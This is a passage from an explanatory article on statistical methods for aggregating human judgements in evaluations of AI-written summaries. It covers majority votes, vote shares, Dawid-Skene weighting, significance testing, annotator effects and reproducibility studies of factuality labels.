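A mixture of easy and hard items shows the effect in numbers. Suppose that 60% of items are easy, and each annotator gets them right with probability 0.9. The other 40% are hard, and each annotator gets them right with probability 0.4. On average an annotator is right 70% of the time, so if errors were independent across the whole study, the majority would improve as in the table above. Here is what happens instead:

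| Annotators per item | Easy items | Hard items | All items | Prediction from p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.352 | 0.724 | 0.784 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.317 | 0.722 | 0.837 |
| 11 | 1.000 | 0.247 | 0.698 | 0.922 |

With three annotators, the gain is 2.4 points instead of the predicted 8.4. With eleven, the majority is slightly less accurate than one person. As the number grows further, accuracy falls towards 60%, because the majority gets every easy item right and every hard item wrong.

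*When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) studies the same pattern in repeated answers from AI models. It cites Chen and colleagues (2024), who showed that accuracy can rise and then fall when items differ in difficulty.

Researchers who find that their annotators are right 70% of the time on test items can't assume that a majority vote will raise this to 78%. They need to know whether the errors are spread over all the items or concentrated on a few that nearly everyone gets wrong. Errors in judging factuality are likely to be concentrated, since most readers tend to miss an inconspicuous mistake such as a wrong digit.

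### What a majority result leaves out

A majority label doesn't show whether the annotators were unanimous. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI systems. The experts could not declare a tie. They were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. One expert was outvoted on the other 42.2%, or nearly 2,400 pairs, but the final labels for these pairs look the same as the unanimous ones.

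Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428. Kappa was higher for reports on law and regulation (0.503) than for those on the arts (0.348).

A majority is more predictable than an individual, so a program might predict the majority's choices more often than the 71.4% that Lv and colleagues treat as a practical upper limit. If 83% of experts would favour the same report in each pair, two experts would agree 72% of the time. A program that always picked the more popular report would then match the majority of three experts 92% of the time.

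A summary that wins 2–1 is also less likely to win again if the study is repeated. If two-thirds of all suitable annotators would prefer summary A, a new panel of three would choose B 26% of the time. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) point out in *STABLEVAL* that removing one annotator can change the result when one vote decides an item. Such changes affect the overall winner only if the systems are close.

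Ignoring the size of each majority can even change which system comes out ahead. Suppose that A wins 60 items by 2–1 and B wins 40 items by 3–0. By majority vote, A wins 60% of the items. But B has 180 of the 300 votes, so a randomly chosen annotator would prefer B's summary 60% of the time.

### Averaging the votes

The simplest alternative to a majority vote is to average all the answers. Researchers give A one point for each vote in its favour and half a point for each tie, then divide by the number of votes:

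A's vote share = (votes for A + ½ × ties) / all votes

For the Harwick bridge story, this gives:

| Question | Votes | Majority result | A's vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | A, tie, A | A wins | 0.83 |
| Coherence | A, A, A | A wins | 1.00 |
| Factuality | tie, B, tie | Tie | 0.33 |
| Saliency | A, B, tie | No majority | 0.50 |

The vote share for factuality still reflects the vote of annotator 2, who noticed the wrong repair bill. Averaged over many items, such lone votes can reveal a difference between systems that does not appear in the majority results.

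Vote shares are also easier to compare between studies. If 55% of annotators would prefer A on every item, A's expected vote share is 55% however many people judge each item. A would win 57.5% of items by majority with three annotators and 59.3% with five, so a larger panel makes A's lead look bigger even when the summaries are the same.

A vote share still hides some disagreement, because two ties and two opposite votes both give 0.5. *DiRAFT* (2026) therefore reports the number of votes for each answer and the number of text pairs, out of 100, on which its two annotators directly disagreed.

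Counting a tie as half a vote for each side is only a convention, and the choice matters most when models are close. Lee calculated the margins between pairs of AI models in three ways. At the tenth percentile, where the models were nearly equal, the margin was 0.133 if ties were left out, 0.105 if they were split, and 0.093 if they counted as votes against one fixed side. Detecting these margins 90% of the time would take 186, 300 and 385 judgements respectively. Leaving out ties therefore makes close models look easier to tell apart than they are.

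### Giving better annotators more weight

A majority vote and a vote share both count every annotator equally. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a statistical model that estimates how reliable each annotator is and weights the answers accordingly. Researchers don't need to know any correct answers in advance. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the model to label videos, describes the procedure in four steps, which for summaries would be:

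1. Make a first guess at the correct answer for each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with these guesses to estimate how often the annotator makes each kind of error.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the most likely correct answer for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Each annotator's error rates form a table called a confusion matrix. It gives the probability of each answer when the correct answer is A, B or a tie. This lets the model distinguish annotators who overlook errors from those who see errors that aren't there.

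In step 3, the probability that an answer is correct is proportional to

(how common the answer is) × (probability that annotator 1 would respond this way if it were correct) × (the same for annotator 2) × (the same for annotator 3)

On the Harwick story, annotators 1, 2 and 3 voted tie, B and tie for factuality. Suppose that a tie is correct on 70% of items, A on 15% and B on 15%. Suppose also that annotators 1 and 3 answer "tie" on 95% of the items where a tie is correct and on 60% of those where one summary is more accurate, and that annotator 2 answers "B" on 90% of the items where B is more accurate and on 2% of the rest.

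| Correct answer | Calculation | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 × 0.60 × 0.02 × 0.60 | 0.0011 | 2% |
| B | 0.15 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.60 | 0.0486 | 78% |
| Tie | 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.95 | 0.0126 | 20% |

The model's result is B, although two of the three annotators answered "tie". Their answers get little weight because they often miss errors, whereas annotator 2 rarely reports an error that isn't there.

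Bonagiri and colleagues keep the probabilities instead of declaring one answer correct. With one point for a win and half a point for a tie, B would receive 0.88 points for this item (0.78 + 0.20/2) and A 0.12. The uncertainty then carries over into each system's total score.

### When the model goes wrong

This example assumes known error rates, but the model has to estimate them from how often annotators agree with one another. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) compares this to a popularity contest. In the earlier example of three annotators comparing 24 pairs, annotator 2 found all eight errors, while annotators 1 and 3 found the same two. Starting from the majority vote, the model would estimate that annotators 1 and 3 made no mistakes and that annotator 2 marked six errors that weren't there. Recalculating the answers would not change these estimates.

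This happens because the model assumes that annotators' responses are independent of each other once the correct answer is known, an assumption that *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) states formally. Shared errors violate this assumption, just as they violate Condorcet's second condition. To find out that annotator 2 is the careful one, researchers need some items with known answers, such as pairs with planted errors.

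*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators whose errors were independent, as the Dawid-Skene model assumes, and gave each item three, five or seven votes. The model was six to seven percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. Its advantage fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points when no annotators were adversarial, and rose to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed things more often than they raised false alarms. The last case resembles factuality checking, but real annotators often miss the same things, which the simulation did not allow.

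A simpler method that gave each annotator a single weight produced the same results as a majority vote with three votes per item. One reason is that each annotator supplied a third of the consensus used to judge their own reliability, so even bad annotators got high weights.

The model can also fail when annotators have different strengths. In *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013), the model does better than a majority vote when most annotators answer at random, because it can identify the few experts. It does worse when there are two types of item and it gives most of the weight to annotators who are good at only one of them. An annotator who checks figures carefully but overlooks false claims about causes could cause this problem in a study of summaries.

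Small studies have too little data for detailed estimates. With three possible answers, each confusion matrix has six independent numbers to estimate. If an annotator judges 24 items and A is more accurate in only four of them, there are only four answers from which to estimate how that annotator responds when A is more accurate.

Related models reduce this problem by estimating fewer numbers or sharing information between annotators. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes GLAD as using one number for each annotator's ability and one for each item's difficulty. A hierarchical version of the Dawid-Skene model pulls each annotator's estimates towards the group average, particularly if that annotator has given few answers.

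In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues tested six models on four datasets. Models that accounted for differences between annotators generally did better, although those that estimated every annotator separately sometimes overfitted. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) nevertheless cites this study, among others, as evidence that a majority vote does better with 10 to 20 good annotators. Its stronger arguments for majority voting are that the method needs no tuning and that anyone can check the result by counting.

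For a typical study with three annotators per item, the majority result and the vote share are good starting points. Researchers can then run a Dawid-Skene model as a check. If the model produces a different winner, they should look at the items that caused the difference before trusting either result.

### Disagreement as noise or as information

Condorcet's theorem and the Dawid-Skene model assume that every item has a correct answer, so anyone who disagrees with it is mistaken. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) rejects this assumption for subjective questions, such as whether a comment is toxic. It argues that a majority vote on such questions silences minority groups, because the larger group can outvote them every time. Adding more annotators from the same population would not change this.

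But some disagreement is noise. The expert judges in Gillick and Liu's study often gave two identical summaries different overall scores, which can't reflect a considered view about quality. Repeating items can help researchers distinguish noise from consistent differences between annotators. If annotators contradict their own earlier answers about as often as they contradict each other, most of the disagreement is probably noise. If their own answers are consistent, they may have different standards, or some may be missing the same errors each time.

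Differences between groups are harder to interpret. Jha found 2,885 items on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other. On 9.2% of these, the experts and crowd workers chose opposite winners. The groups may value different things, but two pairs of people from the same group would also sometimes make opposite unanimous choices by chance.

How to treat disagreement between annotators depends on the criterion. A majority vote suits grammar well because disagreement about it is mostly noise. A sentence usually either breaks a rule or doesn't, so annotators who disagree have probably overlooked a mistake or judged the style instead.

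Most factuality questions also have a correct answer, once the instructions specify whether to check claims against the source or the world. The exceptions are ambiguous claims of the kind that Koupaee and colleagues describe. A dissenter may be the only person who found an error, so researchers should recheck the disputed claim instead of assuming that the majority is right.

Annotators can disagree about coherence because one of them overlooked a missing connection between two sentences, or because they want different amounts of explanation. The vote share is useful here because it estimates what proportion of readers would find summary A easier to follow than summary B.

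Annotators often disagree about saliency because they need different information from a summary. A driver might choose a summary that mentions the ring road, while a local taxpayer might want one that includes who is paying for the repairs. Averaging their votes would suggest that the summaries were equally good, although each is better for one of the readers. Publishing each annotator's answers anonymously lets others look for such patterns.

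*Beyond Majority Voting* groups annotators who tend to agree and takes a separate majority within each group. This requires many people to judge the same items, so a study with only three annotators per item can't do it. Such a study can instead specify the reader in the question, for example by asking which summary would be more useful to someone who drives across the bridge every day. This gives annotators a common standard, which makes a majority vote on saliency easier to interpret.

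## From votes to the claim that one system is better

In the invented study of 120 items, system B won 35 on factuality, system A won 28, 41 were ties and 16 had no majority. Before claiming that B is more accurate, researchers have to turn these counts into a win rate and check whether chance could explain B's seven-item lead.

The win rate depends on what they do with the 57 items that neither system won:

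| Treatment of undecided items | Calculation | B's win rate | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them in the denominator | 35/120 and 28/120 | 29% | 23% |
| Drop them | 35/63 and 28/63 | 56% | 44% |
| Give half of each to each system | 63.5/120 and 56.5/120 | 53% | 47% |

Dropping the undecided items nearly doubles B's lead, from 6 to 11 percentage points.

### The sign test

The sign test calculates how likely a lead at least this large would be if the two systems were equally good. It leaves out ties and treats each remaining item as a fair coin toss.

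Suppose A wins 60 of 100 untied items. The probability of getting 60 or more heads in 100 fair coin tosses is 0.028. B could have led by the same margin, so the two-sided p-value is twice that, or 0.057. This is just above 0.05, the usual threshold for calling a difference statistically significant. With 61 wins the p-value would be 0.035, so the result would be significant if A had won one more of the 100 items.

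A confidence interval is more informative because it shows which win rates are compatible with the data. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) = 0.60 ± 0.096

or roughly 50% to 70%. System A could be far better than B or hardly better at all.

B's lead of 35 to 28 in the invented study has a p-value of 0.45, so it is weak evidence that B is better. Wang and colleagues reported 12 wins and 6 losses for SCURank on XSum, which is also inconclusive because a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven 24% of the time.

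Small studies often miss real differences too. If A would win 60% of untied items in the long run, a study with 100 untied items has only a 46% chance of finding a significant difference. With 200 untied items, the chance rises to about 80%. If half of all items end in ties, as can easily happen with factuality, getting 200 untied items takes 400 in total.

Ties also matter when the result is significant. If A wins 10 items, B wins 2 and the other 108 are ties, the p-value is 0.039. A is probably better where the systems differ, but most readers would not notice the difference.

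Testing four criteria instead of one makes a false positive more likely. If the systems are equally good on all four and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. The true figure is usually lower because the criteria overlap. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. At 0.05/4 = 0.0125, a system needs 63 wins in 100 untied items instead of 61. Researchers can avoid the correction by naming one main criterion before they collect votes and treating the others as exploratory.

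### When one annotator judges many items

The sign test assumes the items are independent, but the same few people often judge all of them. Suppose half of all readers prefer A's style and vote for A on 60% of items, while the other half prefer B's and vote for B on 60%. Across all readers, the systems are equally good. Now suppose three readers judge all 100 items. At least two of them must prefer the same style, so the panel will always lean towards one system. A sign test on the majority results would give a significant result in about 31% of such studies. With three new readers for every item, it would do so in less than 5%.

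The three readers really do prefer one system. The mistake is to conclude that readers in general would prefer it too.

Steen and Markert measured this problem using their ratings of coherence and repetition. They fitted a statistical model to estimate how much annotators and documents varied, set the differences between systems to zero, and used the model to simulate studies. Each study had 100 documents, three judgements per summary, and between 3 and 300 annotators in total. When three annotators judged everything, standard tests gave a false positive in about 40% of trials, compared with a nominal error rate of 5%. Even with 60 annotators, the error rate was about three percentage points too high.

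The simulations used ratings from 1 to 7. Pairwise choices should do somewhat better because an annotator's strictness affects both summaries equally, but they don't remove the effect of an annotator's preference for one system's style. Almost all the studies in Steen and Markert's survey that fully described their design used the risky one, in which a small number of annotators judge every summary.

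A large number of votes can therefore be misleading. *Information Satisfaction* (2026), a study of summaries written in response to search queries, collected 420 pairwise comparisons from 20 annotators. The comparisons also came in groups of three on the same query. Together they provide more evidence than 20 independent votes would, but probably much less than 420 would.

*Hierarchical Indexing for Retrieval-Augmented Opinion Summarization* (2024) limited each participant to five samples, so no individual could much influence its 900 pairwise ratings. But those ratings covered review summaries for only 20 entities, with 45 ratings each. Adding annotators would not reveal whether one system just happened to suit those 20 entities.

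Votes on the same item are also related, since everyone sees the same two summaries. If A gets 180 of 300 votes, a sign test that treats each vote as independent gives a p-value of 0.0007. If those votes come from 100 items and A wins 60 of them, the same test on items gives a p-value of 0.057.

### Two ways to account for annotators

One remedy is a mixed-effects model, which estimates the difference between systems together with the variation among annotators and sources. For a choice between two summaries, a simple version is

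log-odds that annotator j prefers A on source i = β + aⱼ + sᵢ

Here β is A's average advantage, aⱼ is the annotator's personal lean towards A, and sᵢ is how much the source favours A. The model assumes that the leans average zero across all possible annotators, and estimates from the data how widely they vary. If the leans vary widely and the study has few annotators, β will have a wide confidence interval. An ordered version of the model can treat "tie" as an answer between A and B.

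With three annotators, the variation between annotators has to be estimated from only three people's leanings, so the model can't make up for having too few annotators. Steen and Markert found that studies with only a few annotators were much less likely to detect a real difference.

The other remedy is to combine the votes into independent blocks. In the invented study, three different annotators judged each of five blocks of 24 items. Researchers would calculate A's vote share in each block and test the five shares instead of the 120 items. No annotator contributes to more than one share, so the shares are independent as long as no source appears in two blocks.

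Five blocks are too few for a sign test, because even if B led in all five, the p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. With 24 blocks of five items, the p-value would be 0.023 if B led in 18. This design would need 72 annotators instead of 15, and researchers would have to test and train all of them.

Researchers can use a randomisation test, which takes into account the size of each lead as well as which system leads. A program randomly swaps the labels A and B for whole blocks thousands of times and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the real one. Steen and Markert found that this worked as well as a mixed-effects model if there were enough blocks. But researchers have to plan the blocks in advance, because crowd workers who judge as many items as they like will rarely form separate groups.

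### More sources or more votes per source

Evaluators can use 300 judgements to collect three votes on each of 100 items or one vote on each of 300. Collecting three votes per item is usual but often a poor way to find out which system is better.

Suppose that annotators cast 300 votes, reading a source for each, and that each vote has a 55% chance of going to system A, with no ties. If three annotators vote on each of 100 items, A is expected to win 57.5% of the majorities. If one annotator votes on each of 300 items, A is expected to win 55% of the items. A sign test would detect A's advantage 27% of the time in the first design and 39% of the time in the second, because the wider lead from majority voting does not make up for having fewer items.

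Steen and Markert found the same pattern. They compared giving each annotator separate documents with having several annotators judge the same ones, keeping the number of judgements equal. Separate documents always gave a better chance of detecting a difference, particularly in small studies. They also produced system scores at least as close to those of the full study, and usually closer.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, reached the same conclusion for machine translation. Three professional translators per document had marked errors in the output of 15 English-to-German and 13 English-to-Chinese systems. The researchers drew many smaller studies from these data and measured how often a second study put every pair of systems with a significant difference in the same order as the first. Rankings were consistently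 more stable with one rating each on n documents than with two ratings each on n/2 documents.

Giving all systems' translations of a document to the same translator also helped. In English to German, it roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations without grouping. A pairwise comparison of two systems groups their outputs this way automatically.

Riley and colleagues caution that their raters were experts and that a stable ranking can still be wrong.

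Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) seem to give the opposite advice in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They simulated ratings of how toxic or offensive texts are, based on real datasets, to find how much human data it takes to show that one model is better than another. The better model gave ratings from the same distribution as people, and the other was slightly worse. When they measured each model's average distance from the mean human rating, many ratings per item helped. Even with 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 ratings per item.

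This measure treats the human ratings of each item as the target. With only three ratings, the average is a poor estimate of what people think, and the error affects how close each model appears to be to the target. A pairwise evaluation of summaries doesn't require such an estimate for each item, because the votes directly measure which system people prefer.

Homan and colleagues also tested "Wins", the share of items on which one model came closer to the human average. For this measure, more items with fewer ratings per item worked better, because a slightly more precise average rarely changes which model wins an item. Wins resembles a majority vote, which also records only the winner of each item, and the result agrees with Steen and Markert's.

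Their simulations treated all ratings as independent, even though real annotators rate many items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) instead resampled real annotators together with their answers. In one dataset, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. When the simulation kept those people together, the smallest budget that gave a significant result on Wins rose from 500 ratings to 2,500.

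For Wins, the best number of ratings per item was 4 in the dataset of comments but 100 in a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. When Pandita and colleagues kept only five of the 123 raters, the results looked more like those for the comments, which also had five raters per item. The apparent best number may therefore depend on how many raters the original dataset had.

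The two sides mostly answer different questions. Researchers who want to know which system readers prefer on average should usually spend the money on more sources and annotators, with one vote per item. Many votes per item make sense when the result for each item matters, for example to train an automatic judge or to learn what share of readers prefer a particular summary. They also help when sources are scarce, as with specialised medical reviews.

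With single votes, researchers can't measure agreement because no two people judge the same item. They can solve this by having a second annotator judge a sample. *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* did this in a separate part of its evaluation, where annotators answered detailed questions about roughly 600 summaries. Two people annotated 70 of them, which was enough to show that agreement varied widely between questions, with a kappa of 0.85 on the direction of the effect in the target summary but only 0.24 on whether the medical outcomes matched.

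### Ranking three or more systems

With more than two systems, researchers have to combine the pairwise results into a ranking. In the same medical study, five people made 452 pairwise comparisons among six systems. A system earned one point each time a person preferred its summary, and neither system earned a point when the person answered "Neither". The researchers used these points to rank the six systems separately for each person.

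The researchers then combined the five rankings with a Borda count. A system gets one point for every system ranked below it, so first place among six is worth five points and last place is worth none. ITTC-1 came first and SciSpace last, whereas ROUGE had ranked ITTC-1 fifth and SciSpace second.

*Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* tested how stable the combined ranking was with a bootstrap, which repeatedly drew comparisons at random from each person's answers, allowing repeats, and recalculated the ranking. Over 10,000 rankings, the average correlation with the original was 0.716, where 1 would mean an identical order. The broad order is fairly stable, but neighbouring systems could easily change places. The bootstrap kept the same five people, so it doesn't show how much the ranking would change with five others.

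A Borda count is easy to calculate, but a system that beats every other one head to head, called the Condorcet winner, can still lose it. Suppose that three annotators rank the systems A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, but B gets seven Borda points and A gets six because two annotators put A last.

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. If three annotators rank the systems A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Each annotator's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. All three systems get three Borda points, which hides that every pair had a winner. Researchers can find such cycles only in the head-to-head results.

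The Bradley-Terry model, which Hu and colleagues used to rank properties of summaries, can also rank systems by estimating a strength for each one. A program adjusts the strengths until every system's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, strengths of 2.25, 1.5 and 1 fit these results. The model then predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

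Unlike the point totals in the medical study, Bradley-Terry strengths don't favour systems that appear in more comparisons. But the model assumes that one number can describe each system. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 to 40, all three get the same strength, and the model predicts 50 to 50 for every pair. Researchers should therefore compare its predictions with the actual results. They should also use a bootstrap that resamples annotators to see how uncertain the strengths are.

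More systems also mean more tests. Six systems make 15 pairs, and testing each pair on four criteria gives 60 tests. If all the systems were equally good, about three of these tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

### What happened when researchers repeated evaluations

The most direct way to check a claim that one system is better is to repeat the evaluation. The *ReproHum* page of the research centre CiTIUS describes a project to coordinate more than 50 repeats of human evaluations in language processing across many laboratories. The organisers usually assign each experiment to two teams, who work from the same information but don't discuss it with each other.

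Belz and Thomson (2024), in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, and Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, collected many of the results. These are some of the experiments, with the share of pairwise rankings that came out the same way in each repeat:

| Texts and criterion | Annotators per repeat | First repeat | Second repeat |
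|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases: same meaning (2022 experiment) | 180 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Paraphrases: same meaning (2021 experiment) | 120 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Cross-lingual summaries: informativeness | 7 | 6 of 6 | – |
| Generated text: fluency | 96 and 90 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Fact-checking explanations: coverage | 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Summaries of long documents: overall quality | 4 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
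| Scientific definitions: factual errors | 2 | 1 of 3 | – |

The experiment on long documents is the closest to a standard pairwise evaluation. Annotators ranked summaries by two systems, MemSum and NeuSum, with 1 for the better and 2 for the worse. MemSum originally had the better average rank, 1.38 against 1.57. In one repeat it led by 1.27 to 1.33, but in the other it trailed by 1.49 to 1.46. MemSum may still be better, as originally claimed, but even in the repeat where it led, its lead was much smaller than in the original experiment.

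The fact-checking experiment shows that rankings from three annotators can differ when a study is repeated. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) had annotators rank 40 sets of explanations by how well they covered the important points. The resulting order matched the original study's, with the reference explanations first, but the second team's annotators put the references last. Neither team could reproduce the original figures from the original answers, which also raised some doubt about those figures.

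Even with many annotators, repeating an experiment can give a different result if the systems are close. In the fluency experiment, annotators compared DExperts with four other systems. In the original comparison with DAPT, the most common answer was "tie", with 39% of the votes. In the first repeat, DExperts led DAPT by 42% to 40%, and in the second, DAPT led by 41% to 30%. The share of ties also fell, from 33–40% in the original comparisons to 19–23% in the first repeat. The paraphrase systems were much further apart, which probably helped their rankings stay the same when the experiment was repeated.

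Across the experiments from 2023 to 2025, Belz and colleagues found that scores tended to vary less between repeats when there were more annotators, few possible answers and relative judgements instead of ratings. The experiments also differed in their texts, criteria and systems, so these patterns are suggestive but don't establish which feature reduced the variation.

The results on factual errors are less encouraging. In the experiment on scientific definitions, two annotators could search the internet before deciding whether a definition contained an error. In the original experiment, both annotators found an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the large difference between systems almost disappeared.

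In another experiment, people counted the facts in a text that were supported by the data and those that were contradicted by it. Belz and colleagues measured the variation between the original study and two repeats as a percentage of the average score, corrected for the small number of studies. It was 12% for supported facts but 85% for contradicted facts, even though each study had more than 130 annotators. Contradictions are rarer, so a small change in their count is a large percentage, which may explain part of the gap. In a related experiment, pairwise judgements of grammar and coherence varied by 22% and 21%.

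## Why a majority can miss factual errors

Counts of factual errors may have varied so much between repeated experiments because annotators agree less about factuality than about how well a summary reads. Some studies have found this lower agreement, but others have not. Even when annotators agree closely about factuality, they may all have missed the same errors.

### Agreement on each criterion

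In *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs*, Wallace, Saha and colleagues (2020) had doctors judge summaries of clinical trials from five versions of a BART-based system. The doctors rated factuality from 1 to 5 by comparing each summary with the conclusions of a human-written review of the same trials. In a pilot on ten reviews, one of the researchers and a hired doctor reached a weighted kappa of 0.54 on factuality. Weighted kappa treats a small difference between two ratings as partial agreement. On ten further reviews, their kappa for factuality fell to 0.04, although they still gave identical ratings to 80% of the summaries for relevance and 68% for fluency.

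These percentages may exaggerate the contrast. Relevance had only three ratings, and the hired doctor gave the highest one to 96% of the summaries over the whole study. If the researcher gave it to 82%, the two would have matched about 80% of the time by chance. The low kappa on factuality also partly reflects a difference in strictness, since the researcher's scores were 1.62 points higher on average. Both doctors ranked the five versions in roughly the same order.

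The way Wallace and colleagues hired the doctor is more worrying. They tried out three people with medical training, and two gave every summary a high score, even when it blatantly contradicted the review. The researchers rejected both, but on a panel of three, those two would have outvoted the one who noticed the errors.

Other studies find no such gap between criteria. These are the alphas that *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* reports for its ratings, after it had excluded annotators who disagreed with the rest:

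| Collection | Faithfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese novels | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Science news | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| News from several articles | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Scientific talks | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| EU laws | 0.78 | 0.76 |

In *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), annotators agreed more on factuality than on any other criterion, with an alpha of 0.84 compared with 0.76 for relevance. The paper suggests that this was because factuality had a more concrete definition. Faithfulness was also among the criteria with the highest agreement in *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), a study of product summaries. Annotators in that study could check many claims against a list of the product's details, which is much quicker than searching a long article.

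Agreement also depends on who does the checking. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had lightly screened Mechanical Turk workers judge whether 400 short texts, including summaries, were consistent with a source. Three workers judged each text, and their kappa was 0.07. Two of the researchers judged 222 texts, probably harder than average, on which AI models had contradicted the existing labels. Their kappa was 0.49 when they worked independently and 0.85 after they discussed their disagreements.

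### How rare errors lower kappa

Low agreement on factuality can also result from having few errors to find. Suppose two annotators each check 100 summaries and flag five as containing an error, but only one summary is on both lists:

| | Annotator 2 flags an error | Annotator 2 finds none |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotator 1 flags an error** | 1 | 4 |
| **Annotator 1 finds none** | 4 | 91 |

The two annotators agree on 92 of the 100 summaries. By chance they would agree on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905 of them, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. Raw agreement is high only because 91 of the summaries were flagged by neither annotator. Of the nine that at least one annotator flagged, both flagged only one.

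If all nine flags are correct, the table also gives a rough estimate of how many errors both annotators missed. Annotator 2 found one of the five errors that annotator 1 found. If annotator 2 finds a fifth of all errors, the five that annotator 2 flagged imply a total of about 25, of which 16 are on neither list. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by counting how many tagged animals turn up in a second catch. One shared error is too few for a precise estimate, but it strongly suggests that the two lists together are incomplete.

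The share of summaries with errors differs widely between collections. In the data that Koupaee and colleagues used, 10% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries were unfaithful, compared with 49% of the XSum summaries. If two annotators independently flagged 80% of unfaithful summaries and 10% of faithful ones, their kappa would be 0.31 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.50 on XSum, even though their raw agreement would be higher on CNN/DailyMail (81%) than on XSum (75%). Tang, Fabbri and colleagues' ratings of factual consistency fit this pattern, with lower alphas on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum.

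Raw agreement and kappa can therefore rank two studies in opposite orders. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), two annotators checked 269 sentences from news summaries and agreed on 87%. This is less than the 92% in the invented example, but kappa was higher, at 0.67, because chance agreement was only about 61%. Rankings can also differ within a study. In *LOOMSUM* (2026), three annotators rated claims on several criteria, and the criterion with the most identical ratings did not have the highest alpha.

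*The Coverage Illusion* (2026) reports an extreme case. Annotators rated the faithfulness of a question-answering system's answers at 4.78 out of 5 on average, with an alpha of 0.01. The ratings varied so little that a few disagreements were enough to bring alpha near zero, but the annotators still didn't agree on which answers were faulty. The paper attributes the low alpha to the lack of variation, and argues that even perfectly consistent annotators would get an alpha near zero if nearly every answer had the same rating. In fact, alpha would have been 1 if the annotators had agreed exactly on the few answers that deserved less than 5.

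For rare errors, a table of counts like the one above is more informative than either figure alone, because it shows how many summaries each annotator flagged and how often they flagged the same ones.

### When annotators agree and are wrong

*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) tested how many errors different groups of people would find in the same summaries. The study used 32 short stories that amateur writers had posted on Reddit, averaging under 800 words. Language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, wrote three summaries of each story, 96 in all.

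In a first trial, four people from each of two platforms labelled every summary as faithful or unfaithful. A summary passed if at least three of the four called it faithful. On Mechanical Turk, 97% of the summaries passed, compared with 64% on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The researchers labelled the summaries themselves and reported that 45% were faithful. Their later results imply 55%, so 45% may be the share they called unfaithful. Both figures are lower than the pass rates on either platform.

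For the main labels, Subbiah and colleagues hired three Upwork freelancers who had passed a short test. The freelancers judged each summary one sentence at a time and gave a reason for every sentence they rejected. If at least two rejected the same sentence, the whole summary counted as unfaithful. They found 35 unfaithful summaries this way. Their kappa was 0.85, which most researchers would accept as evidence of reliable labels.

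Two more protocols tested whether the freelancers had missed anything. In one, three of the researchers labelled whole summaries and discussed their disagreements until they agreed, which took about ten hours. Before the discussion, they were unanimous on only 46% of the summaries, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. In the other, GPT-4 listed possible inconsistencies in each summary, and three new freelancers wrote whether they agreed with each suggestion before labelling the summary.

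Finally, the researchers merged the results. They accepted every unfaithful summary from the first two protocols, and reviewed those from the third to remove false alarms. The merged labels contain 60 unfaithful summaries:

| Protocol | Kappa | Marked unfaithful | Also unfaithful in the merged labels | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 0.85 | 35 | 35 | 25 |
| Researchers, before and after discussion | 0.27 before | 43 after | 43 | 17 |
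| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions | 0.23 | 65 | 50 | 10 |

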